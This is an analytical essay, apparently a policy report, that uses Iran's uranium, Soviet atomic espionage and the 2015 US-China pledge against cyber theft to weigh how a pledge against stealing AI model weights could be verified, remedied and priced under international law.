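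The uranium seems to have survived. The IAEA estimates that Iran holds 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported an outside estimate that between 265 and 287 kilograms of this stock may be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 at the Fordow plant and the rest at Natanz. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the material was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, and the site is under constant surveillance.

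Observers disagree about how much the strikes achieved. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that wants Iran barred from ever enriching again, argued in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that they set the threat back further than diplomacy ever had, leaving Iran without a working enrichment plant for the first time since 2006. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times that "the capability is largely still there". Both can be right, since the foundation is describing buildings and Geranmayeh is describing material and skill. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reports that American intelligence estimated in the summer of 2025 that the bombing had lengthened the time Iran needed for a weapon to as much as a year, and that two months of war in 2026 did not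 change that estimate.

The 2015 agreement also provided a year, but inspectors were then there to see it begin. By November 2026 they had been shut out of the bombed sites for seventeen months, although the old goal was to check such material every month. In the latest quarter they inspected only the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as not knowing the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material".

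### Controlling what the knowledge needs

Iran's case is also awkward for Nitze's definition because a first bomb would matter at once in a country that is supposed to have none, just as Ford said it would in a disarmed world. He saw the same difficulty in extending a proposed ban on making bomb material from the eight or so nuclear-armed states to every country, and asked whether anyone thought it irrelevant if Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The IAEA made the same judgement in basing its "significant quantity" on the material needed for a single weapon.

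In Ford's disarmed world, the former nuclear powers would all still know how to build the weapons they had given up, and nobody proposes to verify that this knowledge is gone. Nuclear verification has always dealt with this by controlling the material. Safeguards start when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, and they end when it has been used up, diluted past use or put practically beyond recovery. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) recall in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that a 1946 American report went further, warning that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if governments otherwise remained free to exploit atomic energy as they liked.

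The method works because skill can only partly replace uranium. In Cochran's figures, expertise cuts the uranium needed for a 20-kiloton bomb by more than two-thirds, but even the best designers still need 5 kilograms. Enriching it takes large numbers of machines, and inspectors can count both the machines and the material, and governments can remove them. The 2015 agreement sent most of Iran's enriched uranium to Russia, and breakout time lengthened even though Iran's scientists kept their knowledge. Arms control has thus long dealt with irreversible gains by making them slow to use. Whether controlling chips could similarly slow the use of a stolen model is a separate question.

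The approach fails if the scarce material also goes missing. Sources told Reuters in May 2026 that setting Iran's programme back much further might require destroying or removing its highly enriched uranium. Russia has offered to take the uranium, but European governments reject the offer while the war in Ukraine continues, according to Arab News' *Iran nuclear program 'set back' but not wiped out*. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which a few people could move without heavy equipment if the tunnels were open.

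## Soviet atomic espionage, 1941 to 1950

Soviet engineers gained part of their skill from spies inside the British and American bomb projects, whereas Iran's engineers gained theirs by running centrifuges. The Soviet case is the best-documented irreversible theft of strategic information. It can show how such a theft works and what the victims can do about it, but not whether states keep promises not to steal, because Moscow had never promised to leave its wartime allies' secrets alone.

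### What the spies passed on

The first important secret came from London. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. John Cairncross, one of a group of Cambridge graduates spying for the Soviet Union, passed on the committee's report, which reached Moscow by October. The German army was then advancing on the city, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, so nobody acted on it. Stalin ordered a modest research project in September 1942. Its scientific head, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, read the British report that autumn and decided that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. This account comes from the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018 with the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*.

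Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and volunteered to spy for the Soviets the next year. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method that the United States later used almost exclusively, and in August he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the U.S. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, found that the laboratory had withheld no weapons information from him.

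The most valuable information Fuchs gave the Soviets was about the plutonium bomb. A uranium bomb can work by firing one piece of uranium into another. In plutonium made in a reactor, atoms split by themselves so often that this method would start the reaction too early and blow the metal apart. Los Alamos instead surrounded a plutonium core with explosives that squeeze it from all sides at once. Fuchs told the Soviets about both the problem and the solution. The problem was new to them because they had no plutonium to measure. Beria received a detailed plan of the bomb in October 1945, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. In his confession, in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs called passing on the principle of this design the worst thing he had done.

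Others were spying too, though he probably did not know it. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered to spy for the Soviets in 1944 and also described the plutonium bomb to them. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, supplied sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosives. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, gave them uranium samples. Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material in all, according to *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*, an essay that draws on historians' work with KGB records.

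Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to work at its atomic research centre, Harwell, and kept spying until February or March 1949. The Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, credits him with letting Moscow know how few bombs the Americans had (nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948). In 1948 he also reported on a secret conference about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that the Americans were still only considering. He had attended the conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 (Hirsch and Mathews, *The H-Bomb*, 1990).

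### How the codebreakers found Fuchs

American codebreakers exposed him by reading old telegrams. In February 1943 the US Army began a secret programme, later called Venona, to study coded messages between Soviet missions and Moscow. Soviet clerks replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a pad that only the sender and receiver shared. This system is unbreakable if each page of the pad is used only once, but the Soviet office that made the pads had duplicated some pages. By comparing messages that used the same page, the Americans could remove the random numbers and start reconstructing the codebook.

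American codebreakers took years to read the KGB's messages. *The Venona Story*, a history by the US National Security Agency, dates the first break into the KGB's cipher to late 1944 and the first readable passages to the summer of 1946. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists on the bomb project. The codebreakers eventually read about half of the messages the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but fewer than 2 per cent of those from 1942, and they never read any of them in real time.

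The telegrams referred to spies by cover names, so investigators had to work out who fitted the details. They matched CHARLES and REST to Fuchs in the summer of 1949. AFSA (1950), the codebreaking agency at the time, dated the identification to August, the month the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1945 | Beria receives the detailed plan of the plutonium bomb |
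| December 1946 | The first Soviet experimental reactor starts up |
| Early 1949 | Fuchs hands over material for the last time |
| August 1949 | British and American investigators identify him |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests a copy of the American plutonium bomb |
| 27 January 1950 | Fuchs signs his confession |
| 31 January 1950 | President Truman receives the report on the hydrogen bomb and orders work to continue |
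| February 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs |
| 1 March 1950 | A London court sentences him to 14 years |

If we count from October 1945, detection and the Soviet test both came after 46 months. That left no time for a response, even if one could have helped.

The telegrams identified Fuchs, but the British could not use them in court without revealing that the Americans could read them. William Skardon, an MI5 investigator, told Fuchs that MI5 was certain of his guilt, without saying why, and led him to think he might keep his job if he confessed. The investigation itself produced no evidence of spying, according to the National Archives, and the conviction rested entirely on the confession. Hall, whom the telegrams also exposed, admitted nothing when questioned, and the American government never charged him.

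Moscow learned of the codebreaking programme early. It had an agent, William Weisband, inside it, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the KGB, received summaries of the translations. But Moscow could not take back the telegrams that had been intercepted, just as Washington could not take back the bomb design.

### Four years from design to bomb

The plan that Beria received described a plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union did not yet have any plutonium. Making it requires irradiating uranium in a reactor and then chemically separating the plutonium from the used fuel. In August 1945, when Stalin turned Kurchatov's project into a crash programme, the Soviet Union had neither a reactor nor a reliable source of uranium. The IAEA's conversion times, which run from days to months for most bomb materials, would have had little relevance to a state that had yet to produce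 the material.

American officials were trying hard to keep uranium from the Soviets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had a German uranium plant near Berlin bombed, and American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory that was about to pass to the Soviets. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium.

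The policy delayed the Soviets but did not stop them. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Neustadt, a find that Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of the Soviet zone of Germany, and miners, many of them prisoners, later worked deposits in Central Asia. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, and Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that about half of them were prospecting for uranium or mining it.

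Plutonium production then fell behind. Holloway said that engineers had to shut down the first reactor for a year. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that it would be late. The Soviets already had the design, so the two-year delay is good evidence that a shortage of fissile material was holding the project back.

The stolen plutonium bomb design still mattered a great deal because it made the poorer Soviet ore useful. A uranium bomb is much simpler to design, but enriching enough uranium for one from poor ore would have been slower and more expensive than making plutonium. The Soviets produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* argues that the American failure to protect the design undermined the effort to control the ore.

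### How much time the theft saved

In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that four men had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee could only assume that one of them, Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, had passed on what he knew. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reported an interview in which Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, attributed one to two years to Fuchs alone. William Laurence, the science reporter of The New York Times, thought that Fuchs might have saved the Soviets as much as ten years. The Americans who made these estimates knew what the spies had taken but very little about how the Soviets had used it.

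Holloway, who interviewed Soviet weapon scientists, wrote that on the best estimates the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that espionage saved two to three years. Soviet physicists were already capable. In 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. But Kurchatov wrote during the war that the intelligence let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work.

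The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the Soviets saved any time, because they spent so much effort checking what the spies had sent, though he thinks they "saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* treats Holloway's figure as a subjective guess but agrees with him, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That argument is sound, but checking delays the bomb only if it takes longer than making the plutonium. The date of the first Soviet enriched uranium also gives Holloway some support, since the Soviets could not have tested the simpler uranium bomb before 1951 if they had fallen back on it.

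The Soviet program also benefited from what the United States made public. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet engineers used as a guide to separating uranium and a checklist of problems to solve. The bombing of Hiroshima did more to hurry Stalin than four years of intelligence reports had.

Even a small gain in time may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950. *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* cites historians who attribute this change partly to his belief that the bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. If they are right, the Soviet Union benefited from the bomb within a year of testing it. Holloway's evidence is less clear, since he found that the test did not make Stalin feel secure.

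### The American response

Fuchs's description of his courier led the FBI to Harry Gold, and Gold's information led to Greenglass. Greenglass testified that his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius had helped recruit him, and a New York jury convicted them both in March 1951. They were the only members of the ring the government executed.

The United States did most of its tightening of atomic secrecy before anyone had identified Fuchs. Congress passed a new atomic energy law in 1946, and the FBI took over background checks on atomic workers in 1947. The wartime project had accepted a British assurance that Fuchs was trustworthy without asking what it was based on. In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew of no successful atomic spying against the United States since mid-1946, but it had not found everyone who had spied before then. Its list of people who had definitely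 passed on secrets left out Hall and Oscar Seborer, another Los Alamos spy. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that Seborer's role stayed hidden for 70 years until two historians revealed it.

The United States, Britain and Canada suspended their atomic talks when British police arrested Fuchs, according to the UK government's *What's the Context?* (2020). A 1948 agreement between the United States and Britain to exchange technical information had already broken down and needed renegotiating in the autumn of 1949, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. The arrest gave the United States a strong reason not to finish the talks, and Britain introduced more intrusive vetting partly to win back American confidence.

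The hydrogen bomb decision owed much more to the Soviet test than to Fuchs's confession. Lewis Strauss, one of the atomic energy commissioners, proposed an all-out effort on 5 October 1949, five weeks after the test and almost four months before Fuchs confessed, according to Time's *THE ATOM*. The commission's scientific advisers opposed him. Truman decided to go ahead on 31 January 1950, four days after the confession and before the arrest, so the confession could at most have strengthened a case that others had been making since October. The theft still contributed indirectly, to the extent that it had brought the test forward.

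Truman's decision did not restore the American monopoly, but it gave the United States a new lead. The United States tested a ten-megaton hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until November 1955. But Truman's announcement also prompted the Soviet Union to act. Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, and Beria had not acted on the recommendation. Within weeks of the announcement, Stalin signed decrees to build one. This fits Iklé's warning about a faster arms race quite well, although the Soviets would surely have built the weapon eventually.

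### What earlier detection could have changed

The best chance to prevent the loss came before Fuchs reached Los Alamos in August 1944. The British government had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports named him as a communist, but it had no way to check them. Excluding him would have denied Moscow his expert commentary and his data on uranium enrichment, but probably not the bomb design, which Hall also supplied. Still, the Soviets would have had only one good source, and Beria distrusted even good intelligence.

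Another chance to catch Fuchs came in September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa with papers that exposed May. According to Time's *SPIES*, a notebook among the Canadian spy papers contained Fuchs's name, but nobody made the connection for four years. Even a quick arrest could hardly have kept the plutonium design from Moscow, but it would have cut off his later reports on Harwell, the American stockpile and the hydrogen bomb. The hydrogen bomb reports may have been less useful than they sound. Beria gave them to a group under Zeldovich, but a separate group that never saw them, which included Andrei Sakharov, produced the hydrogen design that the Soviet Union tested first, in 1953.

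Earlier detection would also have improved American forecasts. In October 1946 a CIA estimate put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, based on very little evidence, and the forecast remained largely unchanged. If officials had known that the Soviets had a working design, they could have watched for reactors and uranium mines and started debating the hydrogen bomb before the Soviet test forced them to. They could not have done much more to keep uranium out of Soviet hands, because Groves was already doing everything he could, even without knowing about Fuchs.

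Even after Fuchs was caught, his former employers did not know exactly what they had lost. In June 1951, when a member of Parliament asked for more to be published about the atomic spies, Prime Minister Clement Attlee answered that the government could only imagine what the Soviets knew, "because we cannot know" (Hansard, 1951).

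## The 2015 pledge between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping told reporters at the White House that neither of their governments would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. This is the closest precedent for a no-theft pledge covering AI models. American companies had already been losing information for years, and nobody could take it back, so the pledge could only affect future thefts.

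### What the two presidents agreed

The United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (Burke 2021, *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*). The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, adds that each side would respond promptly to the other's requests for help in dealing with hacking, collect electronic evidence and report on its investigations. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of these responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

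The word "knowingly" narrowed the pledge. Obama said that Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion Chinese. Obama added that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every American either. The limit was reasonable, but it meant that an accuser had to link the hackers to the government. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) suggests that the word may have encouraged Chinese hackers to make their links to the state easier to deny.

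The pledge also depended on the hackers' purpose. American officials considered it acceptable to spy for national security but not to help companies, and Burke notes that no Chinese leader had accepted that distinction before. Neither president explained how to tell the two apart. Many technologies have both civilian and military uses, and Chinese leaders may have seen stealing them as a national security matter, which the pledge allowed. A capable AI model also has both uses. Under the 2015 wording, a government that copied one for its army could claim to have kept the pledge, and the owner might have no evidence otherwise until a company started selling a product built on the copy.

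The United States had been pressing China for more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze hackers' property, and by August officials were reportedly preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had benefited from stolen secrets. On 16 September Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop". At the news conference nine days later, a reporter asked whether he was satisfied enough to hold off on new sanctions. According to the Obama administration's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he answered that the question was "are words followed by actions?" and added that he could still sanction hackers for past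 thefts as well as new ones.

Two months later the leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, adopted almost the same wording. China also made similar agreements with several American allies, including Britain.

### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best public evidence on whether China kept its promise comes from FireEye, an American security company that investigates break-ins for its customers. *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 hacker groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted 262 network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, from early 2013 to mid-2016. Of these, 182 were in American networks and 80 were in 25 other countries.

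Monthly Chinese intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, and one of its analysts told FCW that it had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that private security executives and government advisers concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

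But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment during the summit.

FireEye's data came from its investigations, its monitoring service and the security products its customers had installed. It acknowledged that its coverage varied by region with its customer base, but considered the overall picture reasonable. A count of remote entries would not include an employee who copied files onto a storage device, or hackers who had become better at hiding. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014, and some of the new ones were harder to detect.

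The count for the last few months is probably too low, because a report published in June 2016 could not include intrusions that victims had not yet discovered. Discovery can take a long time, as the earlier cases showed. This delay cannot explain a decline that had been under way for two years, but it is a reason to distrust the figure of fewer than five.

The number of break-ins also does not show how much harm they did. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four companies involved in making semiconductors, and FireEye saw no sign that they took any data. From August 2015 to March 2016, another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to send them out of the company's network. FireEye pointed out that navigation technology could serve military or commercial ends, and that it could not tell which without seeing how the thief used the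 data. It therefore could not say whether this intrusion had broken the pledge.

A 90 per cent fall in break-ins would be a great success for protecting trade secrets in general, but it would reassure the owner of an AI model much less, since one successful break-in is enough to steal the model's weights.

### Why the intrusions fell

Xi was reorganising the Chinese army and running a campaign against corruption at the time. FireEye thought that both had led to more disciplined hacking, because they brought scattered units under central control and punished officers who used state resources for their own ends. If FireEye was right, intrusions would have fallen even without the pledge. Burke reports a suggestion that Xi may have accepted the pledge because it sped up changes he already wanted.

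FireEye also gave weight to public exposure and American pressure. In February 2013 its Mandiant unit had published a report accusing the Chinese army's Unit 61398 of years of theft from companies. According to NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US*, Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just become FireEye's chief executive, cited embarrassment over that report and the charges against five of the unit's officers. The timing fits the charges quite well, since the decline began within weeks or months of them. It also fits the army reforms, as Xi had taken personal charge of internet security policy in February 2014.

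In his Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, Chua (2017) compared FireEye's figures with Hackmageddon's records of reported cyberattacks and with changes in Chinese policy. He concluded that the agreement had sped up a decline already under way and that China had made a genuine effort to comply.

Scott Harold of the RAND Corporation told The Cipher Brief that many observers saw the change as "little more than a shift in tactics that is probably temporary", and that China might have turned to targets in other countries. FireEye's figures weaken the suggestion that China turned elsewhere, because its count covered 25 other countries and fell overall, though the groups kept sending deceptive emails to governments and companies in China's neighbourhood. The Cipher Brief also cites an FBI figure, reported by CNN, of a 53 per cent rise in cyber-enabled economic espionage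 between 2014 and 2015, almost all of it linked to the Chinese government. This seems to contradict FireEye's figures, but most of the period falls before the pledge, and the FBI's number could rise simply because more victims came forward.

The pledge can explain only the later part of the decline. The threats that led to it probably had more effect. Christopher Painter, a former top cyber official at the State Department, said it "took two years of pressure to bring them to the table" (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

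### The 2018 finding

In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative accused China of breaking the agreement, as part of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the office respond to unfair foreign practices. In his memorandum on the findings (Federal Register, 2018), President Trump stated that China "conducts and supports unauthorized intrusions" into American companies' networks, and that the hackers had reached technical data, negotiating positions and internal communications, among other things.

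The public evidence for a breach of the pledge was thin. The investigators' 215-page report described more than a decade of hacking, most of it from before the pledge. Mitchell found only one specific example from after 2015, the indictment of a Chinese technology company in 2017. Painter said the report did not clearly show a violation, because it had not established that the state was behind the company's actions. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that "most people think" the deal was holding. Painter had a stake in defending a deal reached while he was in office, but the investigators were also making a case for tariffs.

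In July 2018, almost three years after the pledge, the State Department said only that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence. Two parts of the US government had not publicly agreed on whether China had broken the pledge. That November, the Trade Representative reported that China had not fundamentally changed its practices and that its cyber-theft had grown more frequent and sophisticated, according to Softpedia's *Chinese failed to fix unfair practices behind trade conflict*.

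### A pledge without a compliance framework

David Mussington (2015) predicted this difficulty within two months of the summit, in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, an independent paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses. He asked what kind of agreement it could be when "neither side seeks to verify its tenets". He also complained that nobody had defined the borderline cases, such as whether the pledge protected the operating data of critical infrastructure or left it as a legitimate target for spies.

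Mussington wanted a framework, with agreed facts and definitions, for detecting and documenting violations. It would have to track changes in hackers' behavior after an agreement and in the networks of computers they used to launch attacks. A government that saw hackers building new covert networks might have warning of a theft before it happened. He also thought a framework would protect the wider relationship when an investigator discovered an old intrusion. Without agreed facts, an intrusion that began before the pledge could look like a violation of it.

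Mussington expected the records to show the scale and purpose of the hacking and help companies decide which weaknesses to fix first. They would also add up the losses of the companies the hackers had stolen from, "perhaps providing a basis for redress of claims". He thought deterrence would be weaker without a framework, because attackers could expect that nobody would convincingly identify them.

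A record of losses would be useful even when nobody can recover the data, because a claim for money has to begin with a list of what the thief took. But companies would have to report their losses, and they took no part in the 2015 negotiations. Mussington also did not explain how a framework would establish what a thief intended to do with the data, which determined whether a theft violated the pledge. A pledge that banned the theft of model weights for any purpose would avoid this problem, but its drafters would have to persuade both countries' intelligence services to agree not to target the weights.

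### What the remedies achieved

The United States responded with criminal charges, threats of sanctions and, later, tariffs. The first charges came 15 months after Mandiant's report on Unit 61398, and the pledge came 16 months after the charges. In 2014, prosecutors also charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, with helping to steal designs of American military aircraft from defence companies. He pleaded guilty in March 2016.

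None of these measures provided for compensating victims or returning stolen data. The fact sheet committed both governments to investigate and stop hacking but did not mention stolen files or losses. Obama's sanctions order allowed the government to freeze a hacker's property but did not compensate the hacked company. The 2018 tariffs did not compensate hacked companies because importers pay tariffs to the US Treasury.

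The tariffs were not based on an estimate of losses from hacking. USTR's *Section 301 Investigation Fact Sheet* put the damage from China's unfair practices at $50 billion a year. Peter Navarro, a Trump adviser who helped design the tariffs, told reporters that this figure left out cyber-theft, and that estimates of the losses from cyber-theft alone ran to "hundreds of billions of dollars", according to Asia Times.

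The charges and the threat of sanctions may still have prevented some thefts, if they caused even part of the decline that FireEye saw. Detecting a theft may therefore help prevent later ones, because a punished or frightened thief may leave the next company alone, although it cannot help the company that has already lost its secret. Any such effect depended on China believing the threat, and Iklé had warned that governments drop sanctions to protect policies they care about more. Obama did not impose the threatened sanctions at the summit. As of July 2018, the United States had not publicly used any tool connected with the pledge to signal a violation.

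### What international law requires of a thief

A government whose companies have had secrets stolen could instead bring a legal claim against the thief's government. The general rules are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, adopted in 2001 (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

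To establish a breach, the injured state first has to show that the act broke an international obligation binding the other state at the time, and that it was that state's act. Acts of a government agency count as the state's, as do those of private hackers acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Many hackers would fall outside this rule. FireEye described the Chinese groups as a mixture of soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and often could not tell how far the government directed them. But if a binding pledge also forbade knowingly supporting theft, the state would breach it by giving that support.

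The 2015 pledge was probably a political commitment, not a legally binding one. Obama called it a "common understanding" and said that countries still needed to develop rules for cyberspace that were "enforceable and clear". States can bind themselves without a formal treaty, but only if they intend to, and nothing either president said at the news conference suggested that intent.

Without a binding pledge, the injured state would have to argue that the spying was unlawful in itself, and international lawyers disagree about whether it is. Some argue that breaking into computers on another state's territory violates its sovereignty. Others reply that no treaty generally forbids peacetime spying and that most states do it. A middle position is that an operation that damages systems may be unlawful even if copying data is not. The United States would find it awkward to argue that all such spying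 is illegal, since it defends its own spying for national security. Mussington thought that World Trade Organization rules already committed China to the norm against commercial theft. If he was right, a claim might be possible under trade law, which has its own procedures and remedies.

A state must stop a wrongful act that is still going on and, if circumstances require it, give assurances that it will not repeat the act. The articles distinguish a continuing breach from one that is complete when the act is performed, "even if its effects continue". Copying a model is arguably complete once the transfer ends, which would leave nothing to stop. The drafters of a no-theft pledge could change this by also forbidding each state to keep or run a stolen model. The breach, and the duty to stop it, would then last as long as the state had the file.

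The state must next make restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the act, unless this is "materially impossible" or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001) gives the return of seized ships, documents and works of art as examples. Restitution is impossible if the property has been lost or destroyed, but legal and practical difficulties within the state do not excuse it from making restitution.

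These rules are hard to apply to a stolen model, because returning a copy would achieve nothing and no inspector could confirm that the thief had deleted every copy. The articles allow partial restitution, so a tribunal could still order the state to delete the copies it is known to hold. Restitution would be harder still for copies that have reached other companies. The commentary cites a dispute over forests in Central Rhodopia, in which the arbitrator refused restitution partly because other people had since acquired rights to the forests. According to the commentary, the outcome may depend on whether the new holders acted in good faith.

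**Compensation.** Where restitution cannot repair the damage, the state must pay for whatever a tribunal can assess in money, including lost profits if the claimant can prove them. A government may claim for its companies' losses as well as its own. The payment may not include punitive damages. A tribunal may reduce it if the victim's negligence contributed to the injury or the victim failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage. A developer that ignored warnings about its security might therefore recover less.

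When neither restitution nor money can repair an injury, the responsible state owes satisfaction, which can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret, a formal apology or something similar, in a form that does not humiliate it. This would cost the thief little money, but it might deny the theft, as China indignantly denied the 2013 accusations. An admission would give the victim's government an authoritative finding that it could not otherwise get.

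### Putting a price on a stolen model

Restitution would mostly fail for a stolen model, so a claim would depend on compensation, and a tribunal would have to put a monetary value on the loss. It could start from the cost of training the model, the owner's lost profit, or the owner's lost lead over its competitors.

The difference can be large, as an invented example shows. A developer spends $2 billion training a model and expects it to earn $250 million a month in profit for a year, until a better model replaces it. A competitor with the stolen copy takes a fifth of that profit. The developer had been six months ahead of this competitor and spends $500 million a month on research.

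| Measure | Calculation | Amount | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Cost of the original training | $2 billion | The owner still has the model |
| Lost profit | One-fifth × $250 million × 12 months | $600 million | The owner must prove what it would have earned |
| Lost lead | 6 months × $500 million | $3 billion | A tribunal may find the loss too indirect |

The articles base compensation on the victim's loss, and training cost is a better measure of what the thief saved than of what the developer lost. Courts have awarded replacement cost in other cases. When mines in the Corfu Channel destroyed a British warship, the International Court of Justice awarded Britain £700,087, the cost of replacing it. But Britain no longer had the ship, while a developer whose model is stolen can go on running it.

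Lost profit is the easiest measure to defend in law because the rules expressly mention it. But it is often hard to prove, since customers may have left for other reasons and competitors may have caught up through their own research. It would also be zero for a model the developer had never put on sale, and the owner might lose no customers if the thief used the copy only for military purposes.

The loss of a lead comes closest to what governments fear. The example's figure assumes that the developer could regain a six-month lead by spending six months' research budget, which may be false if its competitor is now moving just as fast. A tribunal may also reject the loss as too remote. The commentary quotes an earlier tribunal that refused damages "too indirect, remote, and uncertain to be appraised", but adds that whether the state caused the harm deliberately may matter. If the lead mattered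 mainly for national security, it would have no market price.

Under some methods of calculating damages, a longer case would mean a smaller award. In a case about a seized factory at Chorzów, an international court ruled that a state unable to return the factory must pay its value at the time of payment. A factory may keep most of its value during a long case, but an AI model may be obsolete before the judgment, so its owner would have to claim lost profits or the model's value on the day of the theft.

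Response costs are easier to prove. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing it. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, about half the claim. A developer could similarly list what it spent investigating a breach and replacing compromised systems. The sum might be tiny compared with the value of the model, and a tribunal might exclude some government expenses. In the case of the *Saiga*, a ship that Guinea had wrongly arrested, judges refused to award compensation for the time of the claimant state's officials because dealing with such incidents was part of their normal work.

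None of the three measures would deter the thief in the example, who saves at least the $2 billion training cost. With a 50 per cent chance of having to pay, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter the theft, and even the largest measure, the lost lead, is only $3 billion.

### The limits on countermeasures

If the state refuses to pay, the injured state may take countermeasures. It may suspend some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer, for example by no longer carrying out an agreement on scientific cooperation. The articles allow this only to make the other state comply, including by paying what it owes. The injured state must first ask for compliance, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may act urgently to preserve its rights. Its measures must be proportionate to the injury and must end once the other state has complied. They may not involve force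 or breach basic human rights.

These rules allow much less than Iklé's punitive response, which was meant to leave the violator worse off for having cheated. They also make it hard to justify stealing a model in return, because a countermeasure must, as far as possible, allow the injured state to resume its obligations later, and copying a model cannot be undone. If the original theft has ended and a court with binding powers is hearing the dispute, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures unless the other side is obstructing the case in bad faith.

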